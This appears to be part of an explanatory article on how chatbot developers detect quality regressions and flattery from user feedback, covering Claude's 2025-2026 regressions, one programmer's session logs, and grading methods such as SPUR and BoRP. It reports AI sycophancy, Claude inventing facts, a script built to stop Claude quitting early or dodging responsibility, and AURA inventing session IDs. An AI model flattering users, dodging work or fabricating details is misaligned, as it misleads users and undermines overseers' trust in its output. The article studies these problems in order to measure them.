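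Companies can avoid some of the conflict by letting people choose the chatbot's personality, as OpenAI now does. But the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that these choices partly depend on the product itself. Using an assigned warm version for a month made people more likely to want an AI companion.

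## Why did user complaints take weeks to confirm the Claude regressions of 2025 and 2026?

When OpenAI A/B tested its flattering GPT-4o update, users liked it even though the answers were worse. With Claude, users twice complained correctly that the answers had got worse, but Anthropic's own tests showed nothing wrong. Each time, the company took more than a month to explain what had happened.

Failed requests are much easier to catch than bad answers, because each one produces an error that software can count immediately, while the same software can't distinguish a bad answer from a good one. On November 27, 2026, an unusual number of requests to Claude Fable 5.2 failed. Anthropic's status page log, *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), shows the first notice at 10:34 UTC and a fix at 10:40, though the errors may have started earlier.

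### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the first set of complaints to bugs in the systems that run Claude.

| Bug | Started | What it did | Requests affected | Fix began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | August 5 | Sent ordinary requests to servers meant for very long conversations, which gave worse answers | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour on August 31 | September 4 |
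| Corrupted text | August 25 | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | Some to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 (share not published) | September 2 |
| Word selection | August 25 or 26 | Sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Some to Haiku 3.5, and probably Opus 3 (share not published) | September 4 |

Users began complaining in early August, when only one of the three bugs, the routing bug, was active. Anthropic found these complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints grew more frequent and persisted. Anthropic had identified the causes by September 12, according to its status log for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025).

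A fault in 0.8% of requests hardly moves an average rating. But the routing was "sticky", so once the wrong kind of server had answered someone, it would probably answer their next messages too. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 messages each and 800 of those messages go to the wrong servers. If the errors fell at random, about 550 people would get at least one bad answer, and most of them would get only one or two. If the errors came in runs of 20, only 40 people would be affected, but each would get 20 bad answers in a row. Those 40 would be sure that Claude had got worse, but the other 960 would have seen nothing to support their complaints.

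Whether people got worse answers also depended on where they used Claude. On Amazon's cloud service, the routing bug never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004%. The other two bugs didn't affect either service. A programmer who used Claude through Google could therefore have correctly told a colleague that it was working fine.

On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads traffic across its servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped the same day, but the company didn't immediately connect them to the change, partly because it had no clear way to match online complaints to its recent changes.

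Anthropic's offline evaluations didn't help confirm the complaints because, the company says, they were noisy and Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a model that writes a broken line of code in a test may run the program, see the error and correct it. The test records a success, but a person watching would have seen the mistake and perhaps lost a few minutes to it.

Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't reported. This protects users, but it meant the engineers couldn't freely look up the bad answers users described. User reports did help with the word-selection bug. After finding it in Haiku 3.5, Anthropic noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fit the same bug, and it reversed the change for that model on September 12.

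### Three changes in spring 2026

Complaints started again in early March 2026, mostly about Claude Code. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, Anthropic blamed three changes to the software around the model.

| Change | Dates | Who could notice it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | People who kept the default | Faster answers with less thinking behind them |
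| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | People who returned to a session after more than an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can later see why it made an edit. To save time and money, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when someone came back to a session after an hour away. But the bug cleared it on every turn from then on. Anthropic believes this also made usage limits run out faster, which users had reported as a separate problem.

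Three programmers comparing notes could have given contradictory accounts of when Claude got worse. One who used the default settings and finished each job in one sitting would have seen Claude get worse on March 4 and recover on April 7. Another who always set the effort to high but left sessions open overnight would have had trouble from March 26 to April 10. A third who used Claude through Anthropic's API, which lets other software call the model directly, would have noticed nothing, because none of the changes affected the API. No single update explains all three accounts, and Anthropic writes that the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation".

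None of the three faulty changes was in effect from April 11 to April 15, yet complaints continued. On April 14, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described widespread complaints from developers and heavy users. Some of these users may have been describing earlier weeks, or may not yet have installed the version with the fix. There may also have been problems that Anthropic's explanation doesn't cover. Either way, the number of complaints in a given week is a poor guide to whether a fix has worked.

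### Why tests and staff use missed the changes

Anthropic had cut Claude Code's reasoning effort on purpose, so it didn't have to search for that change. Some users had complained that Claude thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster for most tasks. Soon after the cut, users began saying that Claude Code felt less intelligent.

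Anthropic then made the setting easier to see and change, but most users kept the default, medium. A developer who looked only at behavior might have mistaken this for satisfaction, since people often leave default settings alone and many may not have connected worse answers with a setting. Anthropic took about a month to reverse the change because it had to choose between users who wanted speed and users who wanted better answers. It later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

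Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause of the reasoning bug. The bug had got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, many of whom weren't using the same version as the public. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so testing the public version didn't reveal it either.

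Anthropic's post calls returning to an old session a "corner case", but some people do this routinely. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) estimates that he spends more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones, in a post named after Anthropic's, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. He had 11 old sessions open when he wrote it. Willison is an unusually heavy user, but heavy users are also the most likely to notice a regression and write about it.

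Anthropic spent several weeks testing the instruction to keep answers short and found no regression. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the system prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic removed it.

A drop of that size is easy to miss because two runs of the same model can well score 2 or 3 points apart on a 500-task test if the model solves 70% of the tasks. Anthropic found this fault within four days, but it was already looking for one because of the earlier complaints.

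### What a written report adds to a count

Anthropic credits users with identifying the 2026 problems by sending reports through Claude Code's /feedback command or posting specific, reproducible examples online.

Anthropic's *Data usage*, a page in the Claude Code documentation, shows that a report contains much more than a rating. Claude Code sometimes asks, "How is Claude doing this session?" Answering sends Anthropic only the rating, though Claude Code may then ask permission to upload the session. The /feedback command sends the whole conversation, including the code.

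If bad ratings in the survey rise from 5% to 6%, the cause could be lower effort, deleted reasoning, a server fault or an influx of beginners. Suppose instead that one user writes, "I came back after lunch and Claude undid the fix it had explained to me before I left." An engineer can test this by opening a session, leaving it for more than an hour and seeing what happens, though the complaint doesn't show how many people have the problem.

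A few reports can help narrow down a cause. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that he had read five transcripts a user had reported. They showed high effort on every request, which ruled out the lower default effort setting. The turns in which Claude invented facts, such as a version number for a payment service, had no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how long to reason, and suggested turning it off.

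No rating could have pointed to adaptive thinking. But five transcripts from one person can't confirm an explanation, and the replies to Cherny were mixed. One user wrote that turning the feature off made a huge difference, and another wrote that the results were still poor. Anthropic's April explanation doesn't mention adaptive thinking.

Written reports also come from a small and unusual group of people. Claude Code turns off /feedback by default for people who use it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. In the Claude apps, Anthropic lets organizations switch off thumbs ratings for their members. Anthropic also removes user IDs from this feedback before using it, which protects privacy but probably makes it harder to tell whether ten complaints came from ten people or one.

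Some faults occur when no one is watching. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a Reddit user who pointed out that a person working with Claude can see a drop in quality and correct it, while an automated process may run several more tasks before anyone notices.

### One programmer's session logs

Claude Code saves its sessions on the user's computer, so users can look for a regression themselves. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude could no longer do complex engineering. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that she based her complaint on over 6,800 sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file).

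The figures match those in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a report that another GitHub user published (benvanik, 2026). Claude wrote it by analyzing that user's own logs, so the evidence seems to come from one programmer, not a team.

| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to March 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edited | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
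| Edits to files Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The share of the user's messages that showed frustration also rose, from 5.8% before March 8 to 9.8% afterwards. The first two measures record what Claude did, so unlike thumbs ratings, they don't depend on the user's mood. They fit the complaint that Claude had started changing code without studying it first.

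The comparison has several weaknesses, though:

- Claude had deleted the January logs, so the good period is only two weeks long. The percentages imply that it contains about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the last period.
- The work changed. In February, the programmer ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March, this rose to between five and ten or more, across ten projects. Someone supervising ten agents may give each of them vaguer instructions.
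- A script that blocked Claude from stopping early or dodging responsibility went off 173 times in 17 days after March 8 and never before. But the programmer added each of its phrases after Claude had used it, and the report doesn't give the date when the script was installed. If it wasn't running in February, the zero means nothing.
- The report claims that requests to Claude rose 80-fold from February to March, and blames much of this on wasted work. It counts 1,498 requests in February but 5,608 messages from the user. Each message normally needs at least one request, so the February count must be incomplete.

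The report's main argument was that quality fell as Anthropic began hiding Claude's reasoning from users. Cherny replied, again as bcherny, that this changed only what users see, not how much Claude reasons, and that the missing text in the saved logs had probably affected the analysis. This answers the claim about hidden reasoning well, but it doesn't explain why Claude was reading fewer files, which the logs still record. Cherny named two other changes that could have reduced reasoning, the lower default effort and the switch to adaptive thinking on February 9. Fortune (2026) later reported that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints.

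According to InfoQ, Anthropic hasn't verified everything in the report, but the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified. The dates match less well, because the number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the earliest of those three changes. Adaptive thinking fits that date better, but a change in the programmer's own work could also explain the drop, and one person's logs can't distinguish between the two.

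## How can user signals be corrected and cross-checked?

When a signal has several possible explanations, a second signal with different weaknesses can sometimes show which is right. Each remedy fixes only some of the problems with user feedback. For example, a random survey reaches people who never click thumbs up or down, but users the chatbot has flattered will still say they are satisfied.

### Asking users at random

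In a prompted survey, the software picks answers at random and asks the user something like "Did this solve your problem?" instead of waiting for users to rate answers themselves. The developer sets the chance that each answer is picked, and so can ask more often about rare topics and correct for this afterwards. If the survey covers 1% of legal answers and 0.1% of all others, each response about a legal answer counts for 100 answers, and each response about any other answer counts for 1,000.

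Many people will ignore the question. Suppose 75% of answers satisfy people, and 25% of satisfied users reply compared with 15% of dissatisfied ones. The survey will show 83% satisfaction. The developer can estimate this bias by following up with some of the people who didn't reply, perhaps with a shorter question, and checking whether their answers differ from the original replies.

Prompted surveys don't produce many ratings either. If the software asks after one answer in 100 and one user in five replies, the developer gets ratings for 0.2% of answers, which is about as rare as thumbs ratings. Detecting a fall in satisfaction from 75% to 73% takes about 7,500 replies per arm, which would require 3.75 million answers in each arm. Asking more often would help at first, but people who see the question often may stop answering it.

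### Weighting by the chance of rating

Developers can also correct existing thumbs ratings by giving more weight to those from people who rarely rate, just as search engines give more weight to clicks on lower results. For example, if daily users were happier than occasional users and ten times as likely to rate, unweighted ratings would overstate how satisfied users are overall.

| | Daily users | Occasional users | Everyone |
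|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that satisfied the user | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Chance of rating an answer | 2% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Thumbs-up | 900 | 60 | 960 |
| Thumbs-down | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Answers each rating counts for | 50 | 500 | – |

The raw thumbs-up share is 87%. The weighted share is correct:

(900 × 50 + 60 × 500) ÷ (1,000 × 50 + 100 × 500) = 75%

The correction makes the estimate noisier, because half of the estimate now depends on 100 ratings from occasional users. The standard error rises from about 1 percentage point to 2.5.

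Weighting corrects only for differences the developer knows about, such as how often someone uses the product. It fails if satisfaction affects who rates, as in the earlier formula for the thumbs-up share. Suppose that within each group, dissatisfied users are twice as likely to rate as satisfied ones. The weighted share then falls to 62%. The raw share of 77% is closer to the truth, but only because its two errors happen to offset each other. A prompted survey in the same week would reveal the problem.

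### Estimating satisfaction from the whole conversation

Regenerating, leaving and writing more messages are all ambiguous by themselves, but the rest of the conversation often shows what they meant. Microsoft researchers built a system called SPUR that has a language model read it all. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, describe three steps:

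1. GPT-4 reads conversations that users rated with a thumb and lists up to three reasons why each user seemed satisfied or dissatisfied.
2. GPT-4 condenses these reasons, one batch at a time, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.
3. For each new conversation, GPT-4 decides which signs are present and scores how much each one probably affected the user, from 1 to 10.

The final score is the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction. For example, if a user thanks the chatbot (7), asks a curious follow-up question (4) and points out a mistake (8), the score is 7 + 4 − 8 = 3.

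Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on Bing Copilot conversations, using about 400 rated ones to write the signs. SPUR's weighted F1 score was 75.4 out of 100, compared with 68.3 for GPT-4 without the signs and 73.3 for a simple regression on a numerical summary of the text. SPUR's advantage over the regression was much larger on three collections of task-based chats, such as booking conversations, where SPUR scored between 59 and 73 and the regression between 29 and 39. The signs don't transfer well between products. Writing new signs for each of these collections raised the F1 score by 9% to 21% compared with reusing Bing's.

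SPUR has to label every conversation as satisfied or dissatisfied, though many are neither. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) added a neutral category and tested SPUR again on the same task-based collections. On two of them, SPUR never scored above 57.

Later methods use newer models, and researchers have compared them with different kinds of human label.

| Method | Compared with | Result |
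|---|---|---|
| SPUR | Bing Copilot users' own thumbs | Weighted F1 of 75.4 |
| GPT-4, in *WildFeedback* | Four experts' labels for 50 conversations | 91.7% accuracy on signs of satisfaction, with precision and recall of about 73% |
| BoRP | Experts' scores for 700 conversations | Agreement of 0.80, where 1 is perfect |
| A SPUR-style grader | Users' own 1-to-5 ratings of each answer | Correlation of 0.13 |
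| A grader with notes on each user | The same ratings | Correlation of 0.36 |

The last two rows come from *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which uses 6,474 answers rated by the 90 Chinese users who received them while planning trips, gifts, recipes or what to learn. The SPUR-style grader could give only two different scores, which partly explains its low correlation, but four other AI graders that had no information about the user did little better (0.16 to 0.21). Reusing the person's rating of a similar earlier answer gave a correlation of 0.33.

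The results in the table aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that graders agree with outside readers much more than with users. Graders and outside readers see the same text, but users also know things outside it, such as whether a suggested gift suited their mother. Users also differ in how generously they rate, though this matters less in an A/B test because random assignment spreads generous and harsh raters evenly across the groups.

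*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method from Alibaba's Qwen unit. The method gives the model the conversation twice, once with an ending that suggests a high score and once with an ending that suggests a low one. Subtracting one set of the model's internal activations from the other removes most of what they share, such as the topic. A small regression trained on the experts' 700 scores then turns the difference into a score from 1 to 5.

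A version built on a smaller model agreed with the experts as well as Alibaba's best text-writing grader did (0.73), and cost $4 per 100,000 conversations instead of $124. A company can therefore score all its traffic, which makes up for the scarcity of ratings. Sun and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for one-message conversations without feedback. That could be a large gap, since a third of the conversations in Google's coding logs had only one message.

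### When the grader likes flattery too

These estimators make signals less sparse and less ambiguous, but they still measure satisfaction. SPUR learns from thumbs ratings, so it also learns the preferences of the people who give them. *WildFeedback* (2024) includes thanking the chatbot and following its suggestions among its signs of satisfaction. If a chatbot praises a user's rash plan to quit their job, and the user thanks it and says they will resign in the morning, the conversation shows both signs.

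Expert labels don't necessarily correct for flattery. BoRP instructs its model to give a high score when a user's behavior fits several scores and the conversation ends well, as flattering conversations often do.

Users' messages reveal some dissatisfaction that thumbs ratings miss. Lin and colleagues trained two small classifiers, one for gratitude and one for complaints, and ran them on a week of Bing Copilot traffic. Users gave more of their positive feedback through thumbs and more of their negative feedback in messages, so counting only thumbs would have overstated their satisfaction.

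### Grading live answers for a named behavior

To detect flattery, a developer has to look for it directly. It can have a grader, usually another AI model, check a random sample of live answers for a behavior the developer has defined in advance. The grades don't depend on the user's opinion, and every sampled answer is graded. If 5% of answers are sycophantic, grading about 7,600 answers per arm is enough to detect a rise to 6%.

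OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, GPT-5's answers were sycophantic 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users. These reductions are close to the 64% found in an offline test, which used prompts chosen because they might draw a bad response. OpenAI called the live figures preliminary and didn't publish the underlying rates or the sample size, so the 69% fall could be from 10% to 3.1% or from 1% to 0.31%.

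OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader produced both scores, the live measurement wasn't independent of training, and the model could have learned to avoid only the sycophancy that grader detects.

The same approach works for factual errors, which users often can't spot. OpenAI used a model with web search to grade GPT-5's answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. The main GPT-5 model gave 44% fewer answers with a major error than GPT-4o did. Human reviewers agreed with 75% of the grader's verdicts, and OpenAI says that when they disagreed, the grader tended to be better at finding errors.

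Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Software picked these out of a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. A classifier then checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

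It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 38% for conversations about spirituality and 25% for those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 ÷ 0.09). Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back (18% compared with 9%). A chart of thumbs ratings couldn't have shown any of this. Anthropic used these findings to decide what to work on, and wrote training scenarios about relationships that included the ways users push back.

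The figures depend on the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5. To protect privacy, Anthropic's staff checked only a small number of its verdicts, on conversations that users had shared as feedback. If a developer knows how often its grader makes mistakes, it can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)

Anthropic's post doesn't give its grader's error rates. As a made-up example, suppose the grader detects 80% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Correcting for these errors would lower Anthropic's overall rate from 9% to about 5%, and raise the two high rates from 25% to about 27% and from 38% to about 44%. The overall rate would change most in relative terms, falling by nearly half.

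False flags matter even more for rare behaviors. OpenAI says that emotional dependence is hard to measure partly because it seems to be uncommon. If it appears in one answer in 2,000, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 5 real cases. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of the other answers would add about 100 false ones.

Companies also define and measure flattery differently. Anthropic counted conversations from ordinary use, while OpenAI's offline test scored answers to difficult prompts. Anthropic's 9% and GPT-4o's 14.5% on OpenAI's test therefore can't show which company's chatbot flatters more. Scores from one company can also stop being comparable. In its August 2026 report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns against comparing new scores directly with older ones because its policies, graders and datasets change. The simplest fix is to keep a sample of old answers and grade them again whenever the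 grader changes.

The biggest weakness of grading live answers is that the developer has to think of the behavior to check for first. Grading for other faults wouldn't have flagged the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update.

### Replaying old conversations

Developers can also grade a new model's answers before anyone uses it. OpenAI does this by replaying past conversations, with identifying details removed, and having the new model write the next answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares the predictions for GPT-5.4 with what happened after release. When the rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay had predicted the direction 92% of the time. Replay is useful for finding large changes, but it provides little information about small ones.

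A replay stops after one answer, so no user reacts to it. It can show that a new model praises a bad idea more often, but not whether the praise would keep someone talking for twenty more messages. The earlier answers in the conversation also come from the old model, and the new one may imitate their tone.

Anthropic uses that imitation as a stress test. It takes conversations that users shared through the Feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude were sycophantic, and has a new model continue them as if the earlier answers were its own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. The test may exaggerate the improvement because Anthropic chose conversations where its older models had failed, and a new model with different weaknesses could pass it. Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed to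 the improvement.

### Reading complaints and sessions automatically

A lower score doesn't show what went wrong. SPUR helps a little because its score breaks down into separate signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction. In Bing Copilot conversations, inaccurate information was a large source of dissatisfaction, while people using a booking chatbot were more often unhappy because they had to do the searching themselves.

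AURA, a system from Disney, goes further. It is for recommenders, which choose the films and shows that a streaming service displays, but it could be adapted to chatbots. Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky (2026), in *AURA*, describe how it works:

1. An AI judge labels each viewing session good or bad.
2. A cheap model sorts the bad sessions into categories, and another pass merges duplicates.
3. A stronger model reads a sample from each large category and suggests a cause. Another checks its claims against the sessions.
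4. The system reads the recommender's code and proposes changes, which engineers review.

On one of Disney's two platforms, the judge labeled 18,901 of 96,801 sessions bad. AURA sorted most of them into eight categories, the largest of which was recommendations from genres the viewer didn't like. It traced much of the problem to a ranking model that relied too heavily on worldwide popularity. The whole run cost about $349.

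Sorting written reports into categories helps for the same reason that slicing traffic does. If a chatbot company's reports rise from 880 one week to 930 the next, the increase could easily be chance. But if reports that the chatbot forgot an earlier decision rise from 10 to 60 while the rest stay level, something has probably broken. An engineer could then look for a change that affects memory, such as the one that deleted Claude Code's reasoning.

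AURA's own results show what can go wrong:

- In an early run, it filled its findings with 904 invented session IDs, some with the names of real collections attached. The software now removes any ID that isn't in the data.
- AURA proposed two fixes for the genre problem on the other platform. Neither improved the rankings in offline tests, so the suggested cause may have been wrong.
- A panel of three AI models upheld the judge's verdicts in 96.0% of sampled sessions on one platform and 87.6% on the other. No people have audited the findings yet, and one of the panel's models came from the same family as AURA's.

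AURA also worked better with a fixed list of 13 categories than when it invented its own. A fixed list suits tracking known problems, but it's risky for detecting regressions because a new fault has no category. On the second platform, 42% of bad sessions didn't fall into any category that AURA reported. A chatbot developer should therefore track how many complaints don't fit the list and have someone read a sample of them.

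### What to check when signals disagree

Signals that respond to different faults sometimes disagree, and how they disagree can suggest a cause. The causes in the table are first guesses, and several may apply at once.

| What the developer sees | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings up, graded quality down | Flattery or a warmer tone | Grade samples from both versions, and from a much older one, for sycophancy and factual errors |
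| Ratings down, graded quality level or up | Less flattery, more corrections and refusals, or different people rating | Break ratings down by topic and type of user, and have people read a sample of the disliked answers |
| Ratings flat, written reports up | A fault that affects a few users repeatedly, or one feature | Sort the reports by product, settings and date, then try to reproduce the fault |
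| Thumbs-up share up, fewer ratings overall | Dissatisfied users have stopped rating, or the buttons have moved | Look at the raw counts and run a prompted survey |
| Thumbs flat, more complaints in messages | Users are complaining in words instead of clicking, or the detector is misreading replies to a new style | Have people label a sample of messages from each version |
| Messages per user up, conversations per user down | People need more attempts to get an answer | Measure the share of messages that repeat or correct something |
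| Return visits up, follow-up surveys worse | Dependence, or advice that people later regret | Compare the median user's visits with the average, and check against a long-term holdout group |
| Offline tests level, users switching back to the old model | A change in style, or a fault that the tests don't cover | Read the conversations just before people switched, where privacy rules allow, and turn them into test cases |
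| Graded score changes, but nobody updated the chatbot | A change in the grader, its instructions or what people ask | Grade a stored set of old answers again |
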